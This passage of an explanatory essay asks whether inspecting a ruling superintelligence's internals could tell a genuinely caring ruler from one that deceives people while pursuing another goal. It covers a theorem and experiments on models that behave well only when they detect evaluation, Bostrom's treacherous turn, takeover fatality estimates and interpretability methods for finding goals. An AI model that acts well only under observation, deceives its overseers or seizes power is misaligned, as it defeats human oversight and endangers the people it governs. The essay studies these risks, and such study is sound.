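# Could people learn a ruling superintelligence's true goals by inspecting its internals?

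## What would looking inside a ruling superintelligence be meant to settle?

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human or human institution at nearly every task that matters for governing. It becomes a ruler once people can no longer overturn its decisions, whether it seized that position or people gave it. No such ruler exists, but researchers and AI companies discuss what life under one would be like. One question they discuss is whether people who couldn't tell its goals from its conduct could discover them by examining the computations that produce its decisions.

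Suppose two superintelligences each govern well for a century. Under both, the courts are fair, the hospitals have what they need, and nobody goes hungry. Both rulers give the same sensible answer when people ask about their intentions. The first is a Steward, whose goals include the good of the people it governs, for their own sake. The second is a Keeper, which treats people well, and manages what they believe, only because this serves some other goal. That goal might be an enormous construction project in space that needs human labor and a calm population for its first hundred years. The Keeper would then stop looking after people once its own machines could do the work.

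The Keeper bears nobody any malice, and its hospitals cure as many patients as the Steward's do. The two systems differ in the condition on which their good treatment of people depends, but during the century that condition never affects how either one acts. Two systems are behaviorally indistinguishable when they have different goals but produce the same observations for everyone who watches them. More observation of the same kind then doesn't help people learn which goals a system has, a point that also has a formal version. Which goals it has matters a great deal to anyone with plans beyond the hundredth year, including the parents of children born in the ninety-ninth.

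### What it means for an AI to hold power

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who writes scenarios about the future of AI, distinguishes two ways people might give power to AI systems. In a trust handoff, people put the systems in a position to overpower them and rely on the systems not to do it. In a decision handoff, the systems make the decisions, either openly or behind a human official who approves whatever they recommend. Either can happen without the other. A company that lets an AI system run its data centers and guard its network, while human directors still decide all policy, has handed off trust but kept the decisions. A city that lets a simple program set its traffic lights has handed off some decisions to a system that could never overpower it.

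After a trust handoff, people have to worry that the systems will turn on them. After a decision handoff, they have to worry about what the systems are steering toward, because even a system that never lies or disobeys may have aims its users do not share. Under a ruling superintelligence, a whole society faces both worries at once.

Handoffs of either kind may be temporary, but handover is the point after which people can regain power only if the system chooses to return it. Handover could happen without a ceremony or a decision that anyone remembers making, and officials could go on signing orders for years after they had lost the ability to refuse.

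AI companies already argue in public about whether people should hand authority to superintelligent AI. In November 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, do so, and that executives at Meta and OpenAI rejected the idea. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a particular task, such as designing a cancer drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

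### What there is to look at

If a ruling superintelligence's conduct does not reveal its goals, the obvious next step is to inspect the machinery that produces the conduct. In today's leading AI systems, that machinery is a neural network. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes such a network as layers of connected processing units, called neurons. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. In the simplest case, a neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. If the numbers 2 and 3 arrive over connections with weights 0.5 and −0.2, the total is 1 − 0.6, and the neuron passes 0.4 to the next layer as its activation.

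The system answers a typed question by turning the words into numbers, putting the numbers through many layers of this kind of arithmetic, and turning the results back into words. Large models add other operations but still have weights and activations. The weights ordinarily stay the same from one question to the next, while the activations depend on the question. Together they make up the system's internals.

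Developers train a neural network by feeding it an immense quantity of examples, and when it makes mistakes, a training algorithm adjusts its weights so that it does better. Bengio and colleagues explain that in an image model, the early layers may learn to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects, without any programmer having specified the steps. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of AI models, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." If an ordinary program served some purpose, it would contain instructions for it that a programmer could look up. A trained network has no such instructions, so if a ruling superintelligence's goal is anywhere in its weights, it is among the same billions of numbers that hold its knowledge of grammar and geography.

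A ruling superintelligence might not be a neural network, but most of what researchers know about interpreting learned systems comes from neural networks, and largely from one design, the transformer. Barez and colleagues list transferring current methods to other designs among the field's open problems.

Interpretability research tries to explain what a model represents and computes by examining its internals. Barez and colleagues point out that it has an advantage over the study of brains, because researchers can readily observe and alter an artificial network's internal states. Altering them helps researchers test what causes a model's behavior. Suppose a certain pattern of activations appears whenever a model discusses medicine. This is only a correlation, and the model may not use the pattern. If removing the pattern changes the model's answers, that is evidence that the pattern helps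 cause them. The survey uses the term *mechanistic* interpretability only for work that engages with the internals and supports causal claims of this sort.

Amodei's 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* gives an example of what looking inside a model can uncover. A user asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Inside the model, a feature for Dallas (a pattern of activity that corresponds to that concept) triggers a feature for Texas, which together with "capital" triggers Austin. The user sees only "Austin", and the step through Texas is visible only inside the model.

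Inspecting a ruler would mean searching for steps like that one behind its decisions. Suppose the Steward and the Keeper both open a new hospital. We would expect the computation behind the Steward's decision to treat the patients' recovery as valuable in itself, while the Keeper's would continue from their recovery to their usefulness, and then to the construction project.

### Evidence from outside and from inside

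People who audit AI systems distinguish black-box from white-box evidence, terms that *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) borrowed from software testing. An auditor with black-box access can give a system inputs and study its outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations, and the freedom to train the system further and see what emerges. It also adds the gradients, which show how a result would shift if a given number inside the system changed slightly. Grey-box access covers the many arrangements in between. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same three levels and counts a model's written reasoning, where evaluators can see it, as black-box evidence. That seems right, since the reasoning is text the model produces, and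 a Keeper could write it with readers in mind.

Casper and colleagues compare a black-box audit to judging software without reading its source code. The comparison slightly overstates what a white-box auditor gains, because programmers write source code in languages that other people can read, while nobody designed a network's weights to be read. The same paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and other records of how developers made and used a system. Under a ruling superintelligence, auditors would have only the records that had survived from before the handover.

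The subjects of the Steward or the Keeper ordinarily see only black-box evidence: a hundred years of laws, budgets, speeches and replies to questions. The reason to look further is that, as Barez and colleagues observe about present models, two models can match in all their inputs and outputs and still carry out radically different computations. An auditor who sees activations should therefore do better than one who does not. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, call this intuition reasonable and have begun to test it.

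### The hope

Amodei hopes for much more than a modest advantage to auditors. His essay looks forward to an "MRI for AI", a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie, deceive and seek power. Developers would use it as doctors use scans, to find a problem, treat it with further training, and scan again to see whether the treatment is working. He doubts that they could rely on outward behavior instead, because deceit is what they would be looking for. He writes that this would be a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but it is plainly unreliable.

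In 2025 he was willing to bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. But Anthropic's researchers had found just over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Meanwhile, AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He therefore described a race between interpretability and model intelligence, which interpretability has to win before models become overwhelmingly powerful.

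That last requirement separates Amodei's case from that of the two rulers. The developers in his essay own the computers, choose which model to scan, build the scanner, and can retrain or withhold a model that does badly. People who inspect a ruler do so after the handover, when the ruler may control the inspection.

### Five conditions for an inspection

Suppose the people under one of the two rulers inspect it and get a clean result, meaning that the inspection reports no sign of a hidden goal. A Steward should yield a clean result if everything works, but a Keeper might yield one too if something goes wrong at any of several points between its goal and the people reading the report. An inspection can settle which ruler they have only if it meets all five of the following conditions.

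1. The goal leaves a readable trace. Somewhere in the weights or the activations, the Steward and the Keeper must differ in a way that reflects their different goals and that an examination could in principle pick up. A difference that exists only in what each would do in the hundred-and-first year, with nothing in the present internals from which anyone could work it out, would not be enough.

2. The system that people read is the one that rules. The weights under examination must be those that make the decisions, and they must run during the inspection as they run in government. An old copy does not meet the condition, and neither does one component of a larger system whose goals lie elsewhere. Barez and colleagues describe an everyday version of the problem: when a model goes on changing after its release, earlier test results describe a past snapshot and not the model now in use.

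3. The instrument is honest. An instrument is any tool, program, machine or AI assistant that people use to read the internals. It is honest if its report depends on what is in the internals and on nothing else, and in particular not on what the ruler would like people to find. The condition covers every link from the chips that hold the numbers to the screen that displays the finding, including any AI assistant that summarizes the finding along the way.

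4. The reader understands the result. A report can be accurate in every detail and still leave its readers unable to say whether they live under a Steward or a Keeper. They have to grasp what the features and steps in the report stand for, and also how these bear on the treatment of people, well enough to tell the two rulers apart. If they take an AI system's word for the meaning, they are relying on one more instrument, to which the third condition applies.

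5. The finding can change a belief or an act. A clean result should make people more confident that they have a Steward only if a Steward is likelier than a Keeper to produce one. If both would produce it equally often, people should believe afterwards exactly what they believed before. The finding can change an act if people have some choice left that they would make differently under a Keeper than under a Steward. Removing the ruler is not such a choice, since handover has by definition put it out of reach, so it would have to be something else, such as whether to go on supplying the labor that the ruler's projects still need.

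## Why might the ruler's conduct not settle the question?

A hundred years of good government is evidence of a ruler's goals only to the extent that the ruler would have behaved differently with different goals. A ruler that can tell when good conduct serves its purposes might behave well either way. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, argues that if a system can tell whether people are checking on it, no finite record of its behavior can show whether it is safe or merely compliant while they check. His paper is about language models, which can already distinguish tests from ordinary use well above chance, according to research he cites.

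### A theorem about watching

The argument rests on his own theorem, in which a hypothesis about a system specifies the system's goals and its policy, meaning how likely it is to take each action in each situation. He assumes that evaluators see the system in only a finite set of situations, that others could arise, and that the policy may depend on a cue that tends to accompany evaluation, such as the wording of a prompt. He also assumes that two hypotheses predict the same behavior in every situation the evaluators see but different behavior in some other situation. No test of behavior within the situations they see can then show which of the two is true.

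The proof is short. Take any record of the evaluators' dealings with the system: a question, an answer, another question, and so on. The probability of the whole record is a product. Each step contributes the chance that the evaluators ask that question, which does not depend on the system's goal, and the chance that the system gives that answer, given the cue and everything that came before. Both hypotheses assign the same chance to every answer, whichever of the possible cues the system receives, so the two products are equal:

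P(record | hypothesis 1) = P(record | hypothesis 2)

No possible record therefore favors either hypothesis, and a longer record only multiplies each side by more equal numbers.

How differently could a system behave when nobody is checking? Santos-Grueiro derives an upper limit from the amount of information that the cue leaks. Let I be the mutual information between the cue and the setting, meaning how much the cue reduces uncertainty about whether an evaluation is under way. Let V be the largest gap, between evaluation and ordinary use, in the probability of any action or set of actions. If the two settings are equally likely to begin with, then

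V ≤ √(2I)

The limit holds because the system learns about the setting only through the cue, so its actions can't carry more information about the setting than the cue does. If the cue is worthless, I = 0 and the system must behave identically in both settings. If I is 0.02 nats (natural units), the gap is at most √0.04, or 0.2. A system that never sabotages its work under evaluation could then sabotage it at most a fifth of the time elsewhere. A perfectly reliable cue has an I of about 0.69, which puts the limit above 1, so it doesn't restrict the system's behavior.

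He illustrates the theorem with simulated agents that must cross a ten-by-ten grid without stepping into lava. In the evaluation layouts, blue guardrails always surround the bridge. In the layouts representing ordinary use, the guardrails appear only half the time, though the lava is just as deadly. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another also tries to save steps, and takes a risky shortcut wherever there are few guardrails. He ran each agent 100,000 times in each setting. Under evaluation, the careful agent failed in 0.009% of runs and the shortcut-taker in 0.008%, so an evaluator who relied only on the score would have picked the wrong one. In ordinary use, the careful agent failed in 0.024% of runs and the shortcut-taker in 48.381%.

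To show that a real network can contain a switch of this kind, he trained a small language model on about 1,500 examples to give one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced ordinary use. With those exact instructions, it chose correctly every time on new prompts. When he reworded them, it chose correctly in only 15.9% of cases and produced no valid label in two thirds of cases. Ordinary training can therefore install such a switch, but this one was crude and he put it there deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often a switch would arise by itself.

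He also notes that the theorem would not apply to a system too simple to respond to context. He doesn't think that tests are useless or that good behavior is a sign of deception. He suggests access to the internals as a possible remedy, because two hypotheses that predict all the same actions might predict different activations. This helps only if the computations differ, which they can even in systems that behave alike in every situation. He doesn't claim that present tools could provide a guarantee, and he considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects a lasting goal rather than a habit tied to the test.

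Another remedy is to take away the cue. Santos-Grueiro trained models so that simple detectors could no longer find information about the setting at a chosen point in their activations. This reduced misbehavior with no measurable loss of usefulness, but the results were uneven. Some models stopped misbehaving although detectors could still find the cue. In others, the misbehavior went away and then came back as he strengthened the training. He concludes that the method makes conditional misbehavior harder without guaranteeing its absence. It also requires people to retrain the system, which they can do only before the handover. The method would be little use against the Keeper with the construction project, because its cue is whether the project still needs human labor, and it could hardly manage the project without knowing that.

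### What changes once the system rules

Developers test a system to decide whether to release it, so a deceptive system has a motive to pass. That motive disappears after the handover, when nobody can fail the ruler. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expects a "treacherous turn" at that point. In his account, an AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates better as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning and begins to remake the world according to its own values.

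*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, explains why an agent might act differently once it becomes strong. While it is weak, it may get more from trading with people than from fighting them, and it has to worry that its operators will shut it down or change its goals. Once it is strong, it can take what it wants and stop its operators from interfering.

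Good conduct before the handover is poor evidence of good intentions, because a Steward would cooperate at that stage and so would nearly any Keeper clever enough to see what was at stake. Good conduct after the handover is better evidence. A system that behaved well only to gain power has no reason to keep pretending once it has succeeded. If the hospitals are still open and the courts still fair ten years later, the ruler is probably not that kind of deceiver.

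This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only hypotheses that agree on everything people have seen. By the fourth year, it no longer covers a Steward and a Keeper that would have turned on people in the third, because the two hypotheses predict different conduct in that year.

### Ten good years

An invented example shows how much people could learn this way. Suppose that at the handover they think there is a 50% chance that the ruler is a Steward, which is certain to behave well. They see a 30% chance that it is an impatient Keeper, which has a 90% chance of turning on them within ten years, and a 20% chance that it is a patient Keeper, which is certain to behave well for at least that long. The ruler then behaves well for ten years. To update their beliefs, people multiply each starting probability by the chance that a ruler of that kind would behave well for ten years, then divide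 each product by the sum of all three, which is 0.73.

| Ruler | Probability at the handover | Chance of ten good years | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steward | 50% | 100% | 0.50 | 68% |
| Impatient Keeper | 30% | 10% | 0.03 | 4% |
| Patient Keeper | 20% | 100% | 0.20 | 27% |

People have good reason to feel better, since the chance that they live under a Keeper of either kind has fallen from 50% to just under 32%. But nearly all of the improvement comes from the impatient Keeper becoming less likely. The Steward is still two and a half times as likely as the patient Keeper, as it was at the start. If an impatient Keeper that has held back so far is again 90% likely to turn in the next decade, a second good decade raises the Steward's probability to about 71%. Further decades add almost nothing, because even ruling out the impatient Keeper entirely would raise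 it only to 0.50 out of 0.70, or 71.4%.

The result depends on how people divide their initial suspicion between the two kinds of Keeper. If they had given 45% to the impatient Keeper and 5% to the patient one, ten good years would have raised the probability of the Steward to 84%. It would have risen to only 52% if those two figures were swapped. So a good record is more reassuring the rarer patient Keepers are.

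Some critics think that fears of a long deception get too much weight. Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares Bostrom to religious thinkers who respond to seemingly pointless suffering by saying that God may have reasons beyond human understanding. When people infer that an AI is benign because it has always seemed benign, Bostrom similarly answers that a superintelligence might be following a long-term plan they can't understand. Danaher suggests that this amounts to David Hume's doubt about induction, on which no number of past sunrises entitles anyone to expect another. Everyone rightly ignores that doubt in daily life, and he wonders whether the debate about AI gives too much weight to merely possible scenarios. He also gives the opposing argument that people have little idea how a superintelligence would reason, and so are badly placed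 to call a scenario outlandish.

The sunrise comparison is only partly fair, since a Keeper, unlike the sun, might have something to gain by being reliable for years and then stopping. But the complaint does bear on the 20% in the table. Being able to imagine a patient Keeper isn't enough to support that figure. There should also be some reason why a system that doesn't value people for their own sake, and has nothing to fear from them, would go on treating them well.

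### Why a Keeper might go on pretending

One reason is a need for workers, as with the construction project. That need may not last long, because a superintelligence would presumably be good at building machines to replace the workers.

A more durable reason is that treating people well may take almost none of the ruler's resources. According to *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a self-described low-effort and speculative piece from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. That delay would lose it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually command. Leaving the Earth's environment intact would take more, but probably still less than a billionth. A very slight motive could therefore be enough for the ruler to treat people well.

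The system would still need a motive to look after people, though, since using even a tiny amount of resources is a waste if it gets nothing in return. Redwood Research mentions that an AI might want to keep human allies for a time, or might expect a reward from other powers that care about humans, such as aliens it meets later. It might also care very slightly about people for their own sake. Strictly speaking, that would make it a Steward, but its care could end as soon as people took slightly more resources to look after.

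The argument that looking after people would take little of an AI's time or resources has other gaps. Even a month's delay could matter a great deal to an AI in enough of a hurry, and several AIs caught in an industrial race might be unable to wait that long. An AI with only a slight motive to keep people alive might also house them in a shelter while it boiled the oceans, rather than give them fair courts and well-stocked hospitals. Redwood Research guesses that if AIs seized power against their developers' intentions, about half of all living people would die on average. If that is roughly right, people who are alive and prospering ten years after a seizure of power have learned a good deal about their ruler, though they can't yet conclude that it is a Steward.

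A ruler might also behave well because it suspects that it is still being tested. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes a way to encourage this suspicion. Humanity, if it ever builds a superintelligence that shares its values, should run many convincing simulations of worlds in which an AI has just taken power. A simulated AI that leaves its humans safe and free would receive ten planets in the real universe. One that harms them would get at best a server to run on. An AI that has really taken power can't tell whether it is in a simulation. If it spares the Earth, it gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it isn't. If it values only planets, sparing people is the better choice whenever it thinks the chance that it is in such a simulation is above one in eleven.

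Matolcsi discusses an objection from Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk, that an AI would have no particular reason to expect its simulators to reward kindness to humans. He replies that the descendants of a species like ours would be at least as interested as anyone in simulating this moment in history, and that an AI could work out what those descendants would want.

The ruler's fear of being in a simulation would fade as it spread through space, because a simulation of so large a world would seem less and less plausible to it. Matolcsi therefore wants to reward only an AI that alters its own code early to commit itself never to harm the people on Earth. Such a ruler would still treat people well once it stopped being afraid, whereas one that had treated them well only out of caution might stop in its second century or its tenth, and people could not guess when from its record.

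Some Keepers might not be pretending. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it does this best by giving helpful answers and making money. It gets better at both until it is clever enough to realize that putting electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain would work better still. Before that realization, it had no plan to conceal. Similarly, a ruler whose goal is to keep its subjects content could have a perfect and sincere record until it thought of an easier way to do so.

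### Does a difference that never shows matter?

If the Keeper's hospitals cure as many patients as the Steward's, one could argue that it doesn't matter who runs them. Danaher considers a similar reply to his own more pessimistic argument. According to this reply, people can recognize the benefits of AI by experiencing them, because whatever seems beneficial to them is beneficial.

This is largely right about a Keeper whose good treatment of people will never end. Perhaps it has committed itself permanently, as Matolcsi proposes, or perhaps its project will need a contented population for as long as there are people. Patients recover and children grow up just as they would have under the Steward. Both rulers say that they value their subjects for their own sake, but this is true only of the Steward, so the Keeper's subjects are being deceived. Someone could reasonably mind that, much as they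 would mind finding out that a lifelong friend had been paid to spend time with them. Others would not care, with some justification, because the loss is small compared with losing the hospitals and hardly worth a dangerous search.

But people can't tell from a ruler's good record whether they are in this fortunate position. In its fiftieth year, the Keeper that will stop looking after people in its hundred-and-first has exactly the same record as the Keeper that never will. To know that the objection applied to them, people would need to know what their ruler's good treatment depends on, which is what they wanted to learn from the inspection.

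The objection does reduce the danger. After the ten good years in the example, people assign a 27% probability to a patient Keeper. If they think half of such Keepers would never turn on anyone, the chance that theirs is a patient Keeper that eventually will is about 14%. The possibility of an impatient Keeper adds at most another 4 percentage points. Ten more good years would remove most of that 4% but leave the 14% almost unchanged.

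## Could complete access reveal a hidden goal in principle?

Suppose the people under one of the two rulers have complete access to its internals. They have the weights it actually runs on, a record of every activation since the handover, and enough computing power to run copies of the ruler, change any number inside a copy and watch what happens. Their instruments are accurate, and the ruler doesn't interfere. No real inspection would go this well, but if people could miss a hidden goal even under these conditions, better tools and a more cooperative ruler would not be enough.

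Inspectors with complete access might still fail to find the superintelligence's goal, either because it has no definite goal or because no workable procedure would uncover the one it has.

### Do a ruler's inner workings decide what it wants?

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that how a system works inside helps determine what it is, even if the difference never affects its behavior. He was writing about intelligence rather than goals. He opposed the idea, which grew out of Alan Turing's test, that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever people type.

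Block imagines a team of programmers who list every typed conversation of an hour or less in which one side's replies make sense. The list is immense but finite, because English has a finite number of words and a person can type only so many in an hour. A machine stores the list. When someone types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types out the second line. When the person answers, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. It always has a sensible reply, yet in Block's view it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking before the conversation began. He concludes that two systems could behave identically, both in the conversations they have and in any others they could have had, even though only one of them is intelligent.

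The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. If each of 100 sentences in a conversation could be any of 10¹⁵ meaningful ones, the list has 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is refuting a claim about what intelligence means. The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) describes Block's argument as the best one against such tests, but a paper by the same author, "There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines", answers it. Another reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but holds that its use of language, rather than its inner processing, shows this.

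Block's argument also applies fairly easily to goals. The equivalent would be a ruler that consists of a huge table listing the decree the Steward would issue in every possible situation. It would govern exactly as the Steward does, but nothing inside it would compare outcomes, and any concern for people would belong to whoever filled in the table. A real ruler could not work this way because the table, like Block's, would be too large. The example still gives some support to the idea that caring about people involves more than acting as if one did.

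The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) argues instead, in *True Believers*, that for a system to really have a belief or desire just means that the belief or desire appears in the interpretation that best predicts the system's behavior. He calls this method of prediction the intentional stance. The predictor treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. The method works well on people and chess computers, and even a little on thermostats.

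Beliefs and desires are still objective on this view. Dennett imagines Martians who know enough physics to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. They would still miss a real pattern in his behavior if they didn't notice that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. Dennett treats it as a separate claim, which might be false, that the brain contains a matching pattern, with a distinct state for each belief. Jerry Fodor, by contrast, held that beliefs and desires are real internal representations that cause people's actions. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) contrasts Fodor's view with purely behavioral definitions of a goal.

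The disagreement matters less for the two rulers than it first appears, because they will eventually act differently. The Keeper with the construction project will stop looking after people once it no longer needs them, while the Steward will continue. The two interpretations predict different conduct in the hundred-and-first year, so at most one of them can be the best interpretation of a given ruler. Dennett can therefore accept that there is a fact about which ruler people have, even before anyone has seen the conduct that would show it.

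Dennett's view and Block's differ on a Keeper that would never stop in any circumstances. Dennett allows that two rival interpretations may be about equally good, and that there may then be no fact about which is right. Someone who extended Block's argument to goals would say that the inner processing could still determine which is right. But this Keeper is the less dangerous kind, because the worst its subjects suffer is being deceived.

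Dennett also gives a reason to expect that an inspection would find something. A thermostat's controls could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its inner states are hardly about temperature at all. If engineers add a camera, a microphone, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer, the device becomes far more complicated inside and could do fewer other jobs. A system that runs hospitals, courts and a space program would be more complicated still, and could do even fewer. Its internals would have to reflect a great deal about the world it governs, though they needn't contain anything like a sentence that states its goal.

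However, the intentional stance is harder to apply to a ruling superintelligence than to a person. With people, Dennett starts from a list of basic desires, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, which he thinks evolution makes safe to assume. Nobody has a comparable list for a superintelligence, which is another reason to examine how it chooses.

### What would count as a goal?

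Researchers could find that a ruler has the concept of a hospital, or of a construction project, and still know little about what it wants. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it might be representing either killing humans or not killing them. Even knowing the complete thought isn't enough, because a system that represents a war starting might believe that it has started, suppose that it has, or aim to start it. Chalmers wants researchers to build a "thought log", a running list of what a system believes and wants. The Keeper's log might record the goal of finishing the project, the judgment that healthy workers would finish it sooner, and the resulting goal of opening a hospital.

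An entry in such a log is a goal rather than a belief because of its role in action. Roughly, Chalmers says, a system desires an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. For an inspection, then, a system has a goal if it represents an outcome and that representation causes it to make choices that favor the outcome across many different situations. A represented outcome that has no effect on the system's choices is only information, and a reflex that produces the outcome in only one situation is closer to a habit.

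Researchers have found simple versions of such goals in small systems. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that moves through mazes containing a piece of cheese. They found 11 channels, or groups of activations, that tracked where the cheese was. They could alter which goal the network pursued by changing a single activation. The network had several goals, which depended on the context, and it represented them redundantly. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar intervention on an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles. The researchers located what seemed to be its plans and wrote worse plans into its internal state, which the agent then carried out.

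Language models are harder to study in this way, but *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes one, GPT-OSS-20B, that had to find its way across a grid. Its activations contained rough maps of its own position and the goal's. Before the model reasoned about a move, they also held information about longer plans; afterwards, that information was more narrowly about the next step. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* proposes three signs that an internal state is a goal: it forms before the action begins, can guide the same future action in different surroundings, and lasts while the system carries the action out.

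In the maze and the grid, the researchers already knew which destination to look for, but a ruler's inspectors wouldn't know which goal to look for. They would also need to find out whether the ruler wants patients' recovery for its own sake. Recovery counts as a goal in both rulers, because the Keeper also represents it and this steers its choices.

A made-up calculation shows how the inspectors might find out. Both rulers are deciding whether to build a hospital that would cure 1,000 people. The Steward values each recovery at 1, so the hospital scores 1,000. The Keeper expects 20 years of work from each patient and values each year at 0.05, so its total is also 1,000. Both build the hospital. The inspectors then copy each ruler and set the value of a year's work to zero in the copies. The Steward's copy still scores the hospital at 1,000, but the Keeper's copy scores it at zero and doesn't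 build it.

The inspectors have in effect shown the copy its hundred-and-first year. Santos-Grueiro's theorem therefore doesn't apply, because it holds only while people never see the situations in which the two rulers would act differently. The inspectors need to find only a belief that the ruler's good treatment of people depends on, not the goal itself.

But they have to choose the right belief to change. If they have never heard of the construction project, they may not think to change the ruler's belief about the value of labor. They could try changing its beliefs one at a time, but it might have two reasons to treat people well, either of which is enough on its own. They would then have to change both beliefs together, and a million beliefs form about 500 billion pairs.

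They also have to interpret what happens. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish knowing that a component matters to a behavior from knowing what it does. Briefly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing because it disturbs other regions that depend on the silenced one, yet birds that have permanently lost the region recover their song. Similarly, a copy of the Steward might close its hospitals after an alteration because the alteration damaged its ability to plan. Other parts of a network can also make up for a missing one, so a copy of the Keeper might keep its hospitals open. Hu and colleagues recommend predicting in advance what should change and what should stay the same. If the altered ruler closes its hospitals but still manages its shipyards sensibly, the inspectors have better evidence that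 its concern for patients was conditional.

A more sceptical view is that such tests always assume part of their answer. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) discusses a study in which researchers trained classifiers to recognize, from a model's activations, whether it had learned from occasional or frequent feedback, and treated occasional feedback as a sign of goal-directedness. The classifiers may work well, but what they reveal about goals depends on that assumption. This is a fair warning about any tool labelled a "goal detector". The problem affects the hospital test less, because people who disagree about what a goal is can still agree that a ruler would abandon them if it no longer needed their work.

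### Why might there be no single feature for deceit?

Some of a model's behaviors correspond to something simple inside it. In several language models, for example, researchers have found one pattern of activity that reliably makes the model refuse a request. If an intention to deceive also had a simple pattern, inspectors could look for it and check whether it was active when the superintelligence assured people of its good will.

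But an intention to deceive has several parts. The ruler must have a view about what is true and about what its listeners believe, predict how its words will change their beliefs, and choose those words to cause that change. A Steward that wants to explain a new tax clearly needs nearly all of this too, because a good explanation depends on what the audience already thinks. The inspectors could find every part in an honest ruler. A deceiver would differ only in how the parts work together, and that difference may have no feature of its own.

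The ruler might also have more than one mechanism for deceiving people. It could use one set of computations to deceive a journalist who asks about its plans and another to deceive a child who asks, so an inspector who found and removed the first set would wrongly think the deception had ended.

The intention also might not be stored anywhere. A chess program that searches through possible moves can find that moving the knight is better than moving the bishop, although that judgment isn't in its code or memory before the search. It depends on how the whole search works. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle described a visitor to a university who sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is, as if it were another building. Someone who had traced every computation in the Keeper and asked which of them was the deceit might be making the same mistake.

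The deceit would still be real, just as the university exists despite the visitor's confusion. But a search for a labeled feature could find nothing in a ruler that was deceiving everyone. An experiment on the whole system works better here. The chess program's preference for the knight can be detected by altering the position and seeing the program change its move, wherever in the program that preference may be.

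### Could two incompatible explanations both fit?

Even if the inspectors produce a detailed account of how the ruler makes decisions, and it passes every check they know, a second team might produce a different account that passes the same checks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied whether this can happen in networks small enough for a computer to list the possible explanations.

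Their first example is XOR, a function that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network could compute this in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and give 1 if either holds. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR perfectly, then used the two main strategies of interpretability research to try to work out how it did so.

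One strategy is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then interpret what its neurons compute. In a network with six hidden neurons, one study found 85 circuits that made no mistakes. Each circuit's neurons could be read as logical steps, such as AND and OR, in an average of 535.8 ways, giving 45,543 possible explanations in total.

The other strategy starts with a possible method of calculation and looks for it inside the network. To count as a match, the method and the network must give the same answer when researchers change an intermediate step in the method and make the corresponding change in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried only two of the 56 formulas for XOR they had listed and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each formula.

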